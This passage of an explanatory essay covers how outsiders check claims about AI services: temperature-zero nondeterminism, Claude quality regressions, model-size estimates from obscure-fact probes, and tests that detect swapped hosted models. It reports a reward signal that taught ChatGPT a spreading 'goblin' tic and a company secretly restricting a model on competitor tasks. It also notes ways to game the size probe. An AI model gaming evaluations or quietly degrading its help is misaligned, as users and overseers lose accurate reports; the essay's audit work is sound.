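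Many people blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people rate a model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and further training adjusts the first model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. The theory was plausible because a reward model scores each answer separately, without measuring variety, so a model can score well by always giving the one answer that raters like best.

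But OpenAI later disclosed that it had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given examples, which in this case were answers written by people and answers from other models that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. One person who had helped popularize the RLHF theory recalled discussing it for months with dozens of others, none of whom had corrected the mistake.

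When announcing its instruction-following models, OpenAI said in a side note that the versions in the API used a "similar but slightly different" method from the one in the research paper. Most readers seem to have assumed that the paper described the product.

Trying the same prompts on a model without this training would also have helped. When researchers later gave the chatbot story to davinci, an older GPT-3 model with no instruction training, the man left in six of the first ten continuations. They used a temperature of 0.3, which probably made the continuations more alike, but the tendency clearly did not require any human feedback.

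The same researchers compared three related models: code-davinci-002 (which had no instruction training), text-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 (which OpenAI did train with RLHF). The RLHF model did not settle on 97. Across four requests for a random number, code-davinci-002 did not have consistently higher entropy than the other two models. However, fine-tuning on highly rated examples seemed to cause the narrowing on the two prompts that had started the discussion.

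There is a theoretical reason why fine-tuning might narrow a model more than RLHF does. RLHF usually maximizes the predicted rating minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

predicted rating − *β* × ln(P(answer) after training / P(answer) before training)

*β* sets the strength of the penalty. If a model used to pick 97 1 time in 100 and now picks it half the time, the penalty on that answer is *β* × ln 50, or about 3.9*β*. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. Researchers disagree about how much the penalty matters in practice.

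The experiment does not rule out that RLHF narrows a model's output, though. One user who wrote poems with both models found that text-davinci-003 had a much narrower range and that its poems all read like greeting cards. OpenAI researchers had also once used reinforcement learning to make a GPT model write more positively, and it ended up steering every story toward a wedding party. The next word in such a story may be hard to predict even when the ending is easy to predict, so entropy measured one token at a time can miss this kind of narrowing.

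RLHF may even have contributed to text-davinci-002 indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated examples used to train it came from a mix of earlier models, with very few from untuned ones. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their narrowness from the examples. Separating the effects of the two methods would require applying both to the same starting model with the same human ratings, and at the time only OpenAI could do that with these models.

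### Varying answers at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the top-scoring token, so the same question should get the same answer each time. In 2023, users noticed that GPT-4's answers varied anyway. Some took this as a sign that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, which OpenAI had not confirmed.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called "experts". To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. If each expert can accept only so many tokens per batch, one user's token may go to a different expert, or to none, because other users' tokens have filled the first. The answer then depends on what other users are requesting at that moment. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why the API output is inconsistent even after the temperature is set*, a user listed this as one of the two most convincing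 theories, along with rounding error in the arithmetic of graphics processors (GPUs).

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which reports an experiment that supports a version of the rounding theory. Computers store most numbers in a neural network to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. In the publication's example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

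The order in which a GPU adds numbers changes with the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the service is. The software splits long sums differently depending on how much work it has to spread across the GPU's cores. The resulting tiny difference in rounding occasionally reverses the two top-scoring tokens, and after one different token the rest of the answer can diverge. Many engineers had believed that the order varied because the parallel cores finish at unpredictable times, but when Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last digit.

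The lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The lab then rewrote the software so that it always added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same.

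Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model. The fix removed the variation but left the experts in place, so in this setup the architecture alone did not cause the variation. The three operations that the lab rewrote (normalization, matrix multiplication and attention) are also part of dense transformers.

This removes most of the support that varying answers gave to the claim that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, though it does not refute the claim. Suppose that 99% of services running mixtures of experts give varying answers at temperature zero, and 95% of services running dense models do. Variation would then raise the odds of a mixture of experts by a factor of only 1.04. Thinking Machines did not test GPT-4, so the experiment can't show why GPT-4's answers varied. Competition for places in the experts could have added to the rounding effect.

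A simple comparison could have given people reason for caution in 2023. Users had seen the same variation in GPT-3 and in the open-weight model GPT-NeoX, both of which are dense.

Even if GPT-4 varied more than other models, the amount of variation is weak evidence about its design, because the number of different answers depends heavily on their length. In the Feynman test, a tester who stopped at 102 tokens would have counted one answer, one who stopped at 103 would have counted two, and one who stopped at 1,000 would have counted 80. A model that writes longer answers will tend to look less consistent, whatever its architecture.

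The batch-size explanation has become popular among engineers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) adopts it for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, but relies on the Thinking Machines result and does not test the cause separately. The fix slows the service, which gives companies a reason not to apply it. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best version of the fixed software.

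### Complaints that Claude had got worse

According to The Decoder, developers were complaining online about the quality of Claude's answers by late August 2025. Some suspected that Anthropic had degraded Claude to save money. Willison (2025) noted this accusation when the company responded to it. On September 9, in an incident log titled *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic attributed the problems to two bugs and denied ever lowering quality on purpose. Eight days later, its engineering report *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) described three bugs.

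The first bug, which began on August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could read much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% two days later. The second bug, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code. The third, a fault in the software that prepares programs for those chips, sometimes excluded the most probable token, so the model produced a less probable one.

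An ordinary benchmark could easily have missed the first bug. If being sent to the wrong server lowered Claude's chance of a correct answer from 80% to 70%, the average would have fallen only to 78.4% at the bug's peak, when 16% of requests were affected. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, a tester would need about 10,000 questions from before the bug and another 10,000 from the peak. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server once was likely to reach it again. Some users therefore had persistent trouble while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Anthropic's own tests did not reveal the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

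The symptoms should have made users doubt that Anthropic had switched to a cheaper model. A smaller model might reason less well, but it would be odd for it to put Thai characters into English sentences. Customers could also have compared Claude on Anthropic's own service with Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service. The routing bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock, about a ninetieth of the overall peak, and the other two bugs did not affect Bedrock. A clear gap between the two services would have suggested a problem with the servers rather than the model's weights. It would not have ruled out deliberate cost-cutting, since a company could cut costs only on its own service.

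Complaints returned in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, Anthropic again named three causes, but one was deliberate. On March 4 it had lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. Its tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" in return for much faster answers. The other two causes were a bug and an instruction with an unexpectedly large effect.

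| Dates in 2026 | Change to Claude Code | Effect | A check open to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Medium reasoning effort by default | Slightly weaker answers | Set the effort back to high |
| March 26 to April 10 | Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning after an hour's pause | Forgetfulness and repetition | Try the task in a new session |
| April 16 to 20 | Limits of 25 and 100 words in the system prompt | A 3% drop on one evaluation | Send the task through the API |

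The API was unaffected, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) reports that the model's weights were also unaffected. Anyone who concluded in March that Anthropic had replaced or retrained the model was therefore wrong, though anyone who suspected that the company had knowingly accepted lower quality was partly right. Anthropic wrote in the same account that it never intentionally degrades its models, which is defensible only if "models" excludes the product's settings. It had announced the change in effort inside Claude Code, so users needed its internal records to learn about the bug but not about that change.

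### Where the goblins came from

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. Some also noticed that it kept mentioning goblins and gremlins, usually in metaphors. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI rejected the explanation that the words had become fashionable online and entered the training data that way, because a general fashion should have affected all of ChatGPT fairly evenly.

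OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase after GPT-5.4 was larger, and OpenAI found the first real clue to the cause by comparing users' settings. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Responses with this setting made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". These figures imply that the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with the setting as without it.

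The instructions only partly explained the goblins. During training, OpenAI had used a reward signal, an automatic score, to encourage answers that suited the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than answers to the same task without those words. The company did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number of datasets that gives this percentage is 21, with higher scores for the goblin or gremlin answers in 16 of them. If chance alone decided the direction in each dataset, 16 or more would show higher scores for those answers about 1% of the time, so even with so few datasets the pattern would probably be real.

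OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as training went on, mentions of goblins also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI's explanation is that the model's own answers were later used as training examples, which reinforced the habit. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

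An outsider could have found out some of this, but not all.

| Finding | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Goblins became more common after GPT-5.1 | Answers to the same questions from before and after the launch |
| The Nerdy setting produces more goblins | The same questions with the setting on and off |
| Nerdy accounts for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblins | OpenAI's usage records |
| The reward favored creature words | Scores from training |
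| The habit spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions during training | Answers saved at several points in training |
| GPT-5.5 learned from examples with goblins | The fine-tuning data |

GPT-5.5's outputs were evidence against the idea that the Nerdy personality's instructions alone caused the frequent mentions of goblins. OpenAI retired that personality in March 2026 and never offered it with GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. An outsider who observed this could have concluded that the habit was now in the model or in some other part of the product, but would have needed the training records to trace it to one reward signal.

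### How far to trust a company's explanation

Companies have an interest in which explanation people accept, because a bug is less embarrassing than a decision to save money at customers' expense. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code had helped raise Anthropic's annualized revenue to $30 billion, much of it dependent on developers' loyalty. When users accused Anthropic of a lack of transparency that April, the company replied that it had documented the causes in full, but customers could not inspect the logs to check. Companies also choose which incidents to explain. OpenAI left the training of text-davinci-002 unclear for months while a false account of it spread.

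Even a sincere explanation can be incomplete. In 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had gotten worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that identical servers all loaded the same unchanging file. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," Clinton wrote, in a comment that Willison preserved. Clinton may have been right about the model file, but the 2025 bugs showed that quality can fall while the file stays the same. According to the postmortem, Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of chips, each with its own adjustments.

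The wording of a denial also matters. The 2025 postmortem, which Willison quotes, stated, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." That sentence does not rule out reducing quality for other reasons. In June 2026, Anthropic's published report on Claude Fable 5 disclosed that the company would deliberately make the model less effective at helping to develop competing frontier models, without showing users when this happened. The methods included changes to the prompt and to the model's internal activity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* puts the share of traffic affected at about 0.03%. The software developer Jonathon Ready objected that a programmer who gets bad advice on an AI project now can't tell whether the model made a mistake or was secretly restricted (*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never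 know*, 2026).

Still, these accounts deserve more weight than a bare denial, because both companies admitted embarrassing mistakes. Anthropic conceded that its tests had missed problems its customers noticed, and OpenAI conceded that it had unknowingly rewarded mentions of goblins. They also gave dates, settings and affected products, which outsiders can compare with answers they saved at the time. The Thinking Machines result is stronger evidence than the company accounts. Other researchers can repeat the test because the model and much of the code are public.

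Outsiders can also check part of the goblin story. OpenAI included a line to suppress mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's instructions for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and has published a command that removes the line. A tester can run the same tasks with and without the line and count the mentions. If they return when the line is removed, the habit does not depend on the Nerdy instructions, which is what OpenAI maintains. The test would not show that a reward signal started the habit.

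Claims about motive are the hardest to check. After the 2025 postmortem, one customer still believed that Claude Code got worse every day around noon Eastern time. Someone could test this by sending the same questions every hour for several weeks. But finding a midday drop would not prove that Anthropic had planned it. Heavy traffic changes batch sizes, and the third bug of 2025 produced wrong results only at certain batch sizes.

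## Estimating a hidden model's size from the facts it knows

It may be possible to estimate the size of a closed model from its answers. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li of Pine AI, a startup that makes an AI assistant, estimated how many parameters closed models have by asking them obscure factual questions. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their main models, and the first version of the paper, from April 2026, got a lot of attention because it put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. The revised version puts it at about 4.7 trillion, with a 90% band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That band is very wide, but most claims about a closed model's architecture include no error estimate.

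### Why facts take up space

A model that has learned to multiply can work out 23 × 47 without having seen the answer, but it has no such way to work out that the Museu da Misericórdia dates from 2006. If it reliably gives that year, training must have stored the fact in its parameters.

Information theory gives a rough measure of the space needed to store a fact. If a founding year could be any year from 1500 to 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, so specifying one takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. Earlier experiments cited by Li found that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits, a founding year takes up four or five parameters, so a model with a billion parameters can store at most about 220 million of them, even if it stores nothing else. Better training can fit more reasoning skill into the same network because one general procedure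 covers many cases. Li calls facts like founding years incompressible because no general procedure can produce an arbitrary date.

By itself, this argument gives only a minimum size, and a very low one. Li's test has 1,400 questions. At 9 bits each, the answers come to 12,600 bits, which would fit into about 6,300 parameters, so a company could train a tiny model to answer every question. The estimates therefore also assume that a model that answers these questions correctly can answer millions of similar ones. A vocabulary test similarly uses 100 words to estimate how many thousands a person knows. Web pages mention some facts constantly and others almost never, and larger models retain more of the rare ones.

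### Seven tiers of questions

Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200, from common knowledge to extremely obscure facts. The table gives an example from each tier and the share of its questions that each of three models answered correctly. Gemma 3 27B is an open-weight model from Google with 27 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.7 Code is a Chinese one with about a trillion.

| Tier | Example | Gemma 3 27B | Kimi K2.7 Code | GPT-5.5 |
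|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The capital of Norway | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | The year Hunan Normal University opened | 64% | 97% | 99% |
| 4 | The year Lawrence Heritage State Park opened | 36% | 91% | 96% |
| 5 | The founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine | 15% | 81% | 95% |
| 6 | The founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 6% | 23% | 67% |
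| 7 | The country where Tadekho Hill stands | 8% | 15% | 20% |

Six "landmark" models of increasing size determined the tiers. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if a model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 7.6 billion does not. Tier 7 holds the questions that none of the six could answer. Li threw out about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which usually means the question is ambiguous.

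GPT-5 wrote most of the questions in the first two tiers. It was of little use for the harder ones because a model can't write reliable questions about facts it hasn't learned. Most of the hard questions come from Wikidata, a public database, or concern computer scientists of varying fame. For each scientist, the model being tested has to name the research field and a paper, system, institution or co-author, because the field alone is often easy to guess. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, another AI model, graded the answers.

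### From a score to a size

Li tested 100 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line to 93 of them:

*A* = 0.159 × log₁₀(*N*) + 0.242

*A* is the average of the seven tier scores and *N* is the number of parameters in billions. A model ten times as large should score 15.9 points higher. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li turns the formula around:

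*N* = 10^((*A* − 0.242) / 0.159)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.826 and dividing by 0.159 gives 3.67, and 10 to the power 3.67 is about 4,700 billion, or 4.7 trillion.

Because the score is in the exponent, a small change in it changes the size estimate a lot. One extra point adds about 16% to the estimate, and five extra points roughly double it. The choice of questions contributes little to the uncertainty. By the standard-error formulas given earlier, a different set of equally hard questions would typically move GPT-5.5's score by about 0.7 points, which changes the estimate by 11%. Most of the band arises because some models score far higher or lower than others of the same size, and asking more questions wouldn't reduce that variation.

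### Checking the line against known sizes

This inference has a better basis than most guesses about closed systems because it is calibrated on models of known size. Li removed each of the 93 models in turn, refitted the line to the other 92, and used it to predict the size of the missing one. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.48; 72% of predictions were within a factor of 2, and 86% were within a factor of 3. The line also does well on open models from two companies whose main models are closed, estimating 106 billion parameters for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 25 billion for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Li's list includes no open-weight model from Anthropic, so nobody can check the line that way for Claude.

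Knowledge of obscure facts also tracks model size better than ordinary benchmark scores do. Among 30 open models with published scores on GPQA Diamond, an advanced science test, size explained 52% of the variation in those scores and 90% of the variation in scores on Li's test of obscure facts.

An easier version of the problem came up in 2021, when OpenAI sold access to four models named Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci without giving their sizes. OpenAI had already published test scores for GPT-3 models of eight known sizes. Outsiders matched the four models' scores to these and estimated their sizes at roughly 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Those models belonged to one family and had similar training, whereas Li has to compare GPT-5.5 with models from other companies, which made their own choices about data and training.

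The seven models that Li left out are a reason to distrust the 90% band. Li excluded them because they refused too many questions or because later training had damaged their recall. That makes sense for finding the typical relation between size and knowledge, but an outsider can't tell whether a closed model has the same problems. Size explains 91% of the variation among the 93 models and 81.5% among all 100. Li's full results include some large errors, such as an estimate of 4 billion parameters for an 80-billion-parameter model from Tencent and 8 billion for a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek V3.1.

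### Thinking and refusing

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model in the test, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Turning on its thinking mode, in which it reasons before answering, raised its score by 17.3 points. That increased the formula's estimate of its size about twelvefold, from 181 billion to 2.2 trillion parameters, although the weights were the same.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, the smaller model in Pro's family, has 284 billion parameters, but the line puts it at 1.5 trillion with thinking off. A tester who compared the two with thinking off would conclude that Flash was eight times the size of Pro, when it is less than a fifth of the size. Thinking usually affects the score much less than this, raising it by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points with thinking on, which cuts its estimated size to a fifth of what it is with thinking off.

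Refusals cause a similar problem. The test counts them as wrong answers, according to *IKP*, Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry for it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, which gives an estimate of 236 billion parameters (band 74 to 753 billion). The same method gives estimates of 892 billion for Opus 4.5, 1.3 trillion for Opus 4.6 and 538 billion for Opus 4.7. Li attributes the decline to the later models refusing far more often, and doesn't believe that Anthropic kept shrinking its best models.

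This explanation is plausible, but the answers can't confirm it. On tier 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 77% of the questions correctly and refused 15%. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85%. Based on their overall scores, the formula estimates 1.1 trillion parameters for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49 billion for Sonnet 4. Anthropic may have trained Sonnet 4 to refuse when unsure, built a smaller network, or both. The test also encourages refusals, because all 345 questions about computer scientists include an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know the person. Requiring a best guess, as in the earlier example of chatbots A and B, would better measure what a cautious model knows. Until someone tries that, the estimates for Claude are best treated as minimums, which is how Li describes them.

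### The first version and its hidden floor

In the first version, a model lost a full point for each wrong answer, to discourage guessing. A model that guessed a lot could score below zero on a hard tier. According to the paper, these negative scores counted in full. In May 2026, two outside researchers reran the analysis and found that the code had instead replaced every negative tier score with zero.

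This floor raises small models' scores more than large models' because small models guess wrongly more often. In the revised data, Gemma 3 27B answered 6% of tier 6 correctly and 93% wrongly, so its score would be −87% with a one-point penalty and zero with the floor. Raising the small models' scores flattens the line. With the same data and penalty, the floor lowers the slope from 29.5 points per tenfold increase in size to 16.5, so five extra points multiply the estimated size by 2.0 instead of 1.5.

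The two researchers also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Many were about a scientist who shares a name with another, and one was about the highest peak in Bangladesh, where newer surveys had changed the answer. After they removed the floor and these questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters.

| Analysis | Treatment of wrong answers | Estimate for GPT-5.5 | 90% band |
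|---|---|---|---|
| First version, April 2026 | One-point penalty, with floor | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29.0 trillion |
| Outside check, May 2026 | One-point penalty, no floor | 1.5 trillion | 0.3 to 8.3 trillion |
| Revised version, by July 2026 | No penalty | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

The corrected line fitted the open models less well overall, but its estimates were closer for some of the large ones. For Kimi K2.5, which has just over a trillion parameters, the estimate fell from 3.1 trillion to 680 billion. For DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion, it rose from 424 billion to 760 billion. The two researchers warned against treating 1.5 trillion as GPT-5.5's real size. They took the drop in its estimate as evidence that the method depends too much on choices like the floor.

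Li conceded most of this. The paper had taken about four days, AI agents had done much of the work, and nobody had reviewed it before publication. Li recalculated GPT-5.5's size under various combinations of penalty, floor and calibration models, and got results between 1.9 and 10.4 trillion parameters. Li agreed that the method could not yet give reliable sizes for closed models.

### Does dropping the penalty settle it?

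The revision gives zero points for a wrong answer, so scores can't fall below zero and the floor no longer matters. Li also removed 89 doubtful questions, which changed the estimates for leading models by less than 5%.

Li drops the penalty so that nobody can adjust it to get a preferred answer. This is a good reason, but it doesn't make the new estimates more accurate than those from other rules. With a two-point penalty and a floor, the line fits the open models about equally well (size explains 92% of the variation, against 91% with no penalty). But the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion parameters to 1.5 trillion, and the one for GPT-4.1, which guesses freely, falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion. GPT-4.1's estimate therefore goes from about four times that of Opus 4.7 to slightly below it. The open models can't show which rule is right for these two.

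Without a penalty for wrong answers, lucky guesses count as knowledge. SmolLM2-360M, an open model with 362 million parameters, got 18% on tier 7, and GPT-5.5 got 20%. The two models are unlikely to store nearly the same number of extremely obscure facts. Li accepts that guessing accounts for part of the tier 7 scores.

The result is still sensitive to the fitted line. Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026), the page for the project's software, gives a slope of 0.149 and an intercept of 0.218. Putting GPT-5.5's 82.6% into that formula gives about 12 trillion parameters instead of 4.7 trillion. The two lines may come from different versions of the data, in which case a score from one version shouldn't be used with the line from the other, but a user could easily make that mistake.

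### What held up

The basic relation held up in the outside check. Scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size under every scoring rule tried, although the slope and scatter differ between rules.

On many benchmarks, new models match much larger older ones. One well-known estimate is that the size needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. If that were true of obscure facts, models of a fixed size would gain about 1.3 points a month on Li's test. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain at a fixed size was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to +0.33. On GPQA Diamond, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month. The two outside researchers reran the time analysis with adjustments for company and model family, and the result barely changed.

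Size estimates depend on this stability. If newer models scored higher at the same size, a line fitted to older models would overstate their size. But at the upper end of the interval, scores would rise by about 4 points a year at the same size, and an estimate based on year-old models would be almost 80% too high.

### Training choices and the trillion-parameter gap

Estimating size from the line assumes that companies put similar effort into teaching their models obscure facts, and the open models show that they don't. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 358 billion parameters but as much factual knowledge as a typical model with 1.1 trillion. Several small Qwen models have much less knowledge than their size would suggest. A company that cares mainly about programming might reasonably leave facts such as founding dates to a search engine, and the line would then underestimate the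 size of its models.

A company could also manipulate the result. The questions are public, so it could add the answers to its training data to make a model look bigger, or instruct the model to decline obscure questions to make it look smaller. Pine AI's software page links to a note on how easily an operator can do this, and to a second version of the method designed to resist it. Hidden web search could also inflate a score, but Li considers that unlikely in the models tested because none got more than about 28% on tier 7, and a search engine would quickly find many of those answers.

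The main weakness in estimating the size of the largest closed models is the lack of open models of similar size. Above about a trillion parameters, the line is based on DeepSeek V4 Pro and the Kimi models. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is almost three times the size of the largest of these, so it assumes that the line stays straight at sizes where nobody has checked it.

It also relies heavily on tier 6. GPT-5.5 gets at least 95% on each of the first five tiers, and about three fifths of its lead over Kimi K2.7 Code comes from tier 6 alone. That tier consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly and Kimi K2.5 did not, so K2.5's close relatives were likely to do badly on it. Li gives no estimates for the Gemini 3 models in the main results because the same selection favors them. More open models with several trillion parameters would improve the method more than thousands of extra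 questions would.

The same answers have a second use, since models that share unusual mistakes may have a common origin.

### Estimates from price and speed

The usual alternative is to estimate size from a service's prices and how fast it generates text. The hardware has to read the parameters used for each token from memory, which limits its speed. If a group of chips can read 24 trillion bytes per second and a chatbot running on them generates 100 tokens per second, the chips can read at most 240 billion bytes per token. At one byte per parameter, the model uses at most 240 billion parameters per token.

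An outsider must guess most of the numbers in this calculation. If the company stores each parameter in half a byte, the limit doubles to 480 billion. A small helper model that drafts several tokens at a time could also make a large model much faster. An outsider can do a similar calculation using prices and the cost of running the chips, but prices include an unknown profit margin. Li says such estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or more, and considers the two approaches about equally precise.

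The approaches also measure different things. In a mixture-of-experts model, speed and running cost depend largely on the number of parameters used for each token, while knowledge seems to depend more on the total. Among the open mixture-of-experts models in Li's test, total size explained 67% of the variation in scores, and the number of parameters used per token explained 41%. Part of this gap may arise because the number used per token varies less from model to model. Qwen3-235B uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. For a model like this, estimates from speed and from facts could differ by a factor of ten and both be right.

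The research organization Epoch AI has estimated model sizes from price and speed. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), published in its newsletter, describes how OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, though OpenAI never confirmed the last figure. Erdil concluded that the leading models of late 2024 were about a tenth the size of GPT-4.

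Li's line gives a much smaller drop. GPT-4's score of 68.6% corresponds to about 620 billion parameters, a third of the reported 1.8 trillion. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models in late 2024, scored 65.4%, or about 390 billion. GPT-4o refused more of the hard questions than GPT-4 did (42% against 24% on tier 5), which should have made the drop larger, so refusals can't explain why it is so small. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o more thoroughly on obscure facts, the figure of 1.8 trillion may be too high, or GPT-4o may be larger than a tenth of GPT-4.

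## Recognising a model and its relatives from their answers

GPT-4o's size is hard to estimate from its score because training and refusals also affect the score. Finding out whether two services run the same model is easier because the tester doesn't have to separate those causes. The tester needs reference answers known to have come from a particular model, and a way to tell whether new answers differ from them by more than chance.

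### Comparing two samples of answers

Companies that host open-weight models could save money by quantizing them or swapping in smaller ones without telling customers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting such changes as the standard statistical problem of testing whether two samples, here answers from the reference model and answers from the service, could have come from the same source.

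In the basic version, the tester sends 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, each 100 characters long, and asks for a continuation of up to 50 tokens. The temperature is 1, and each side answers each prompt about ten times. Two answers are rarely identical, even from the same model, so counting exact copies would reveal little. Gao and colleagues instead take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. They combine the counts in a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

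distance = average matches within the reference + average matches within the service − 2 × average matches between the two

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of the 50 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 14, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If both sides ran the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To judge whether 6 is large, the tester can pool the answers, split them into two groups at random, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the distances from the random splits, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

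The measure compares one position at a time, so it misses differences in how models combine words. If one model writes "red car" half the time and "blue van" the other half, and another does the same with "red van" and "blue car", the distance between them is zero.

In simulations, the test typically had about a 77% chance of detecting quantization or watermarking (median power 77.4%). Watermarking hides a statistical pattern in the text so that a company can recognize its own output. The test did much worse when the only change was from full to 16-bit precision. It always detected a swap between two different models, except within the Llama family, where it caught some swaps only about 75% of the time. It also detected further training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the training was on computer code and the test was on Wikipedia text.

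Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered one of four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run the originals themselves. They accepted a service if its answers were consistent with the original at either full or 16-bit precision. Eleven of the 31 were consistent with neither, including all four of Perplexity's services and three of Amazon's four. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

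Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but Perplexity had not necessarily substituted another model. The hosted version's answers seemed less varied than the original's, which a lower temperature applied behind the scenes could explain. The test shows that answers differ, but the cause could be the weights, the sampling settings, stored answers or a bug.

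Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Together AI's services passed every test, even though it was one of only two companies that disclosed changes of this kind, in its case mentioning quantization. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, but the researchers shared no results with any of the companies before publication.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much worse results. On smaller models, the test detected quantization less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. The results may differ partly because the 77.4% is a median that also covers watermarking. The paper also reports large distances between copies of the same model, even from a reputable provider, because different serving software can produce different answers from the same weights. A tester can therefore miss a real change or flag a harmless one.

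A company could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. The expected distance is proportional to the square of the share of requests sent there, so if one request in ten goes to the substitute, the distance is 1% of what a complete swap would produce. At the peak of Anthropic's routing bug in August 2025, when 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, the distance would have been 2.6% of the distance for a complete swap.

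A tester who can run the reference model can also use its token probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the service and about 100 from the reference model. The test then uses the reference model's probabilities to rank the service's answer among the others. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly.

Outsiders can't run a closed model themselves, but they can compare its new answers with earlier ones. A tester who saved answers in March can find out whether the service has changed by June, but not why.

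### Classifiers for known models

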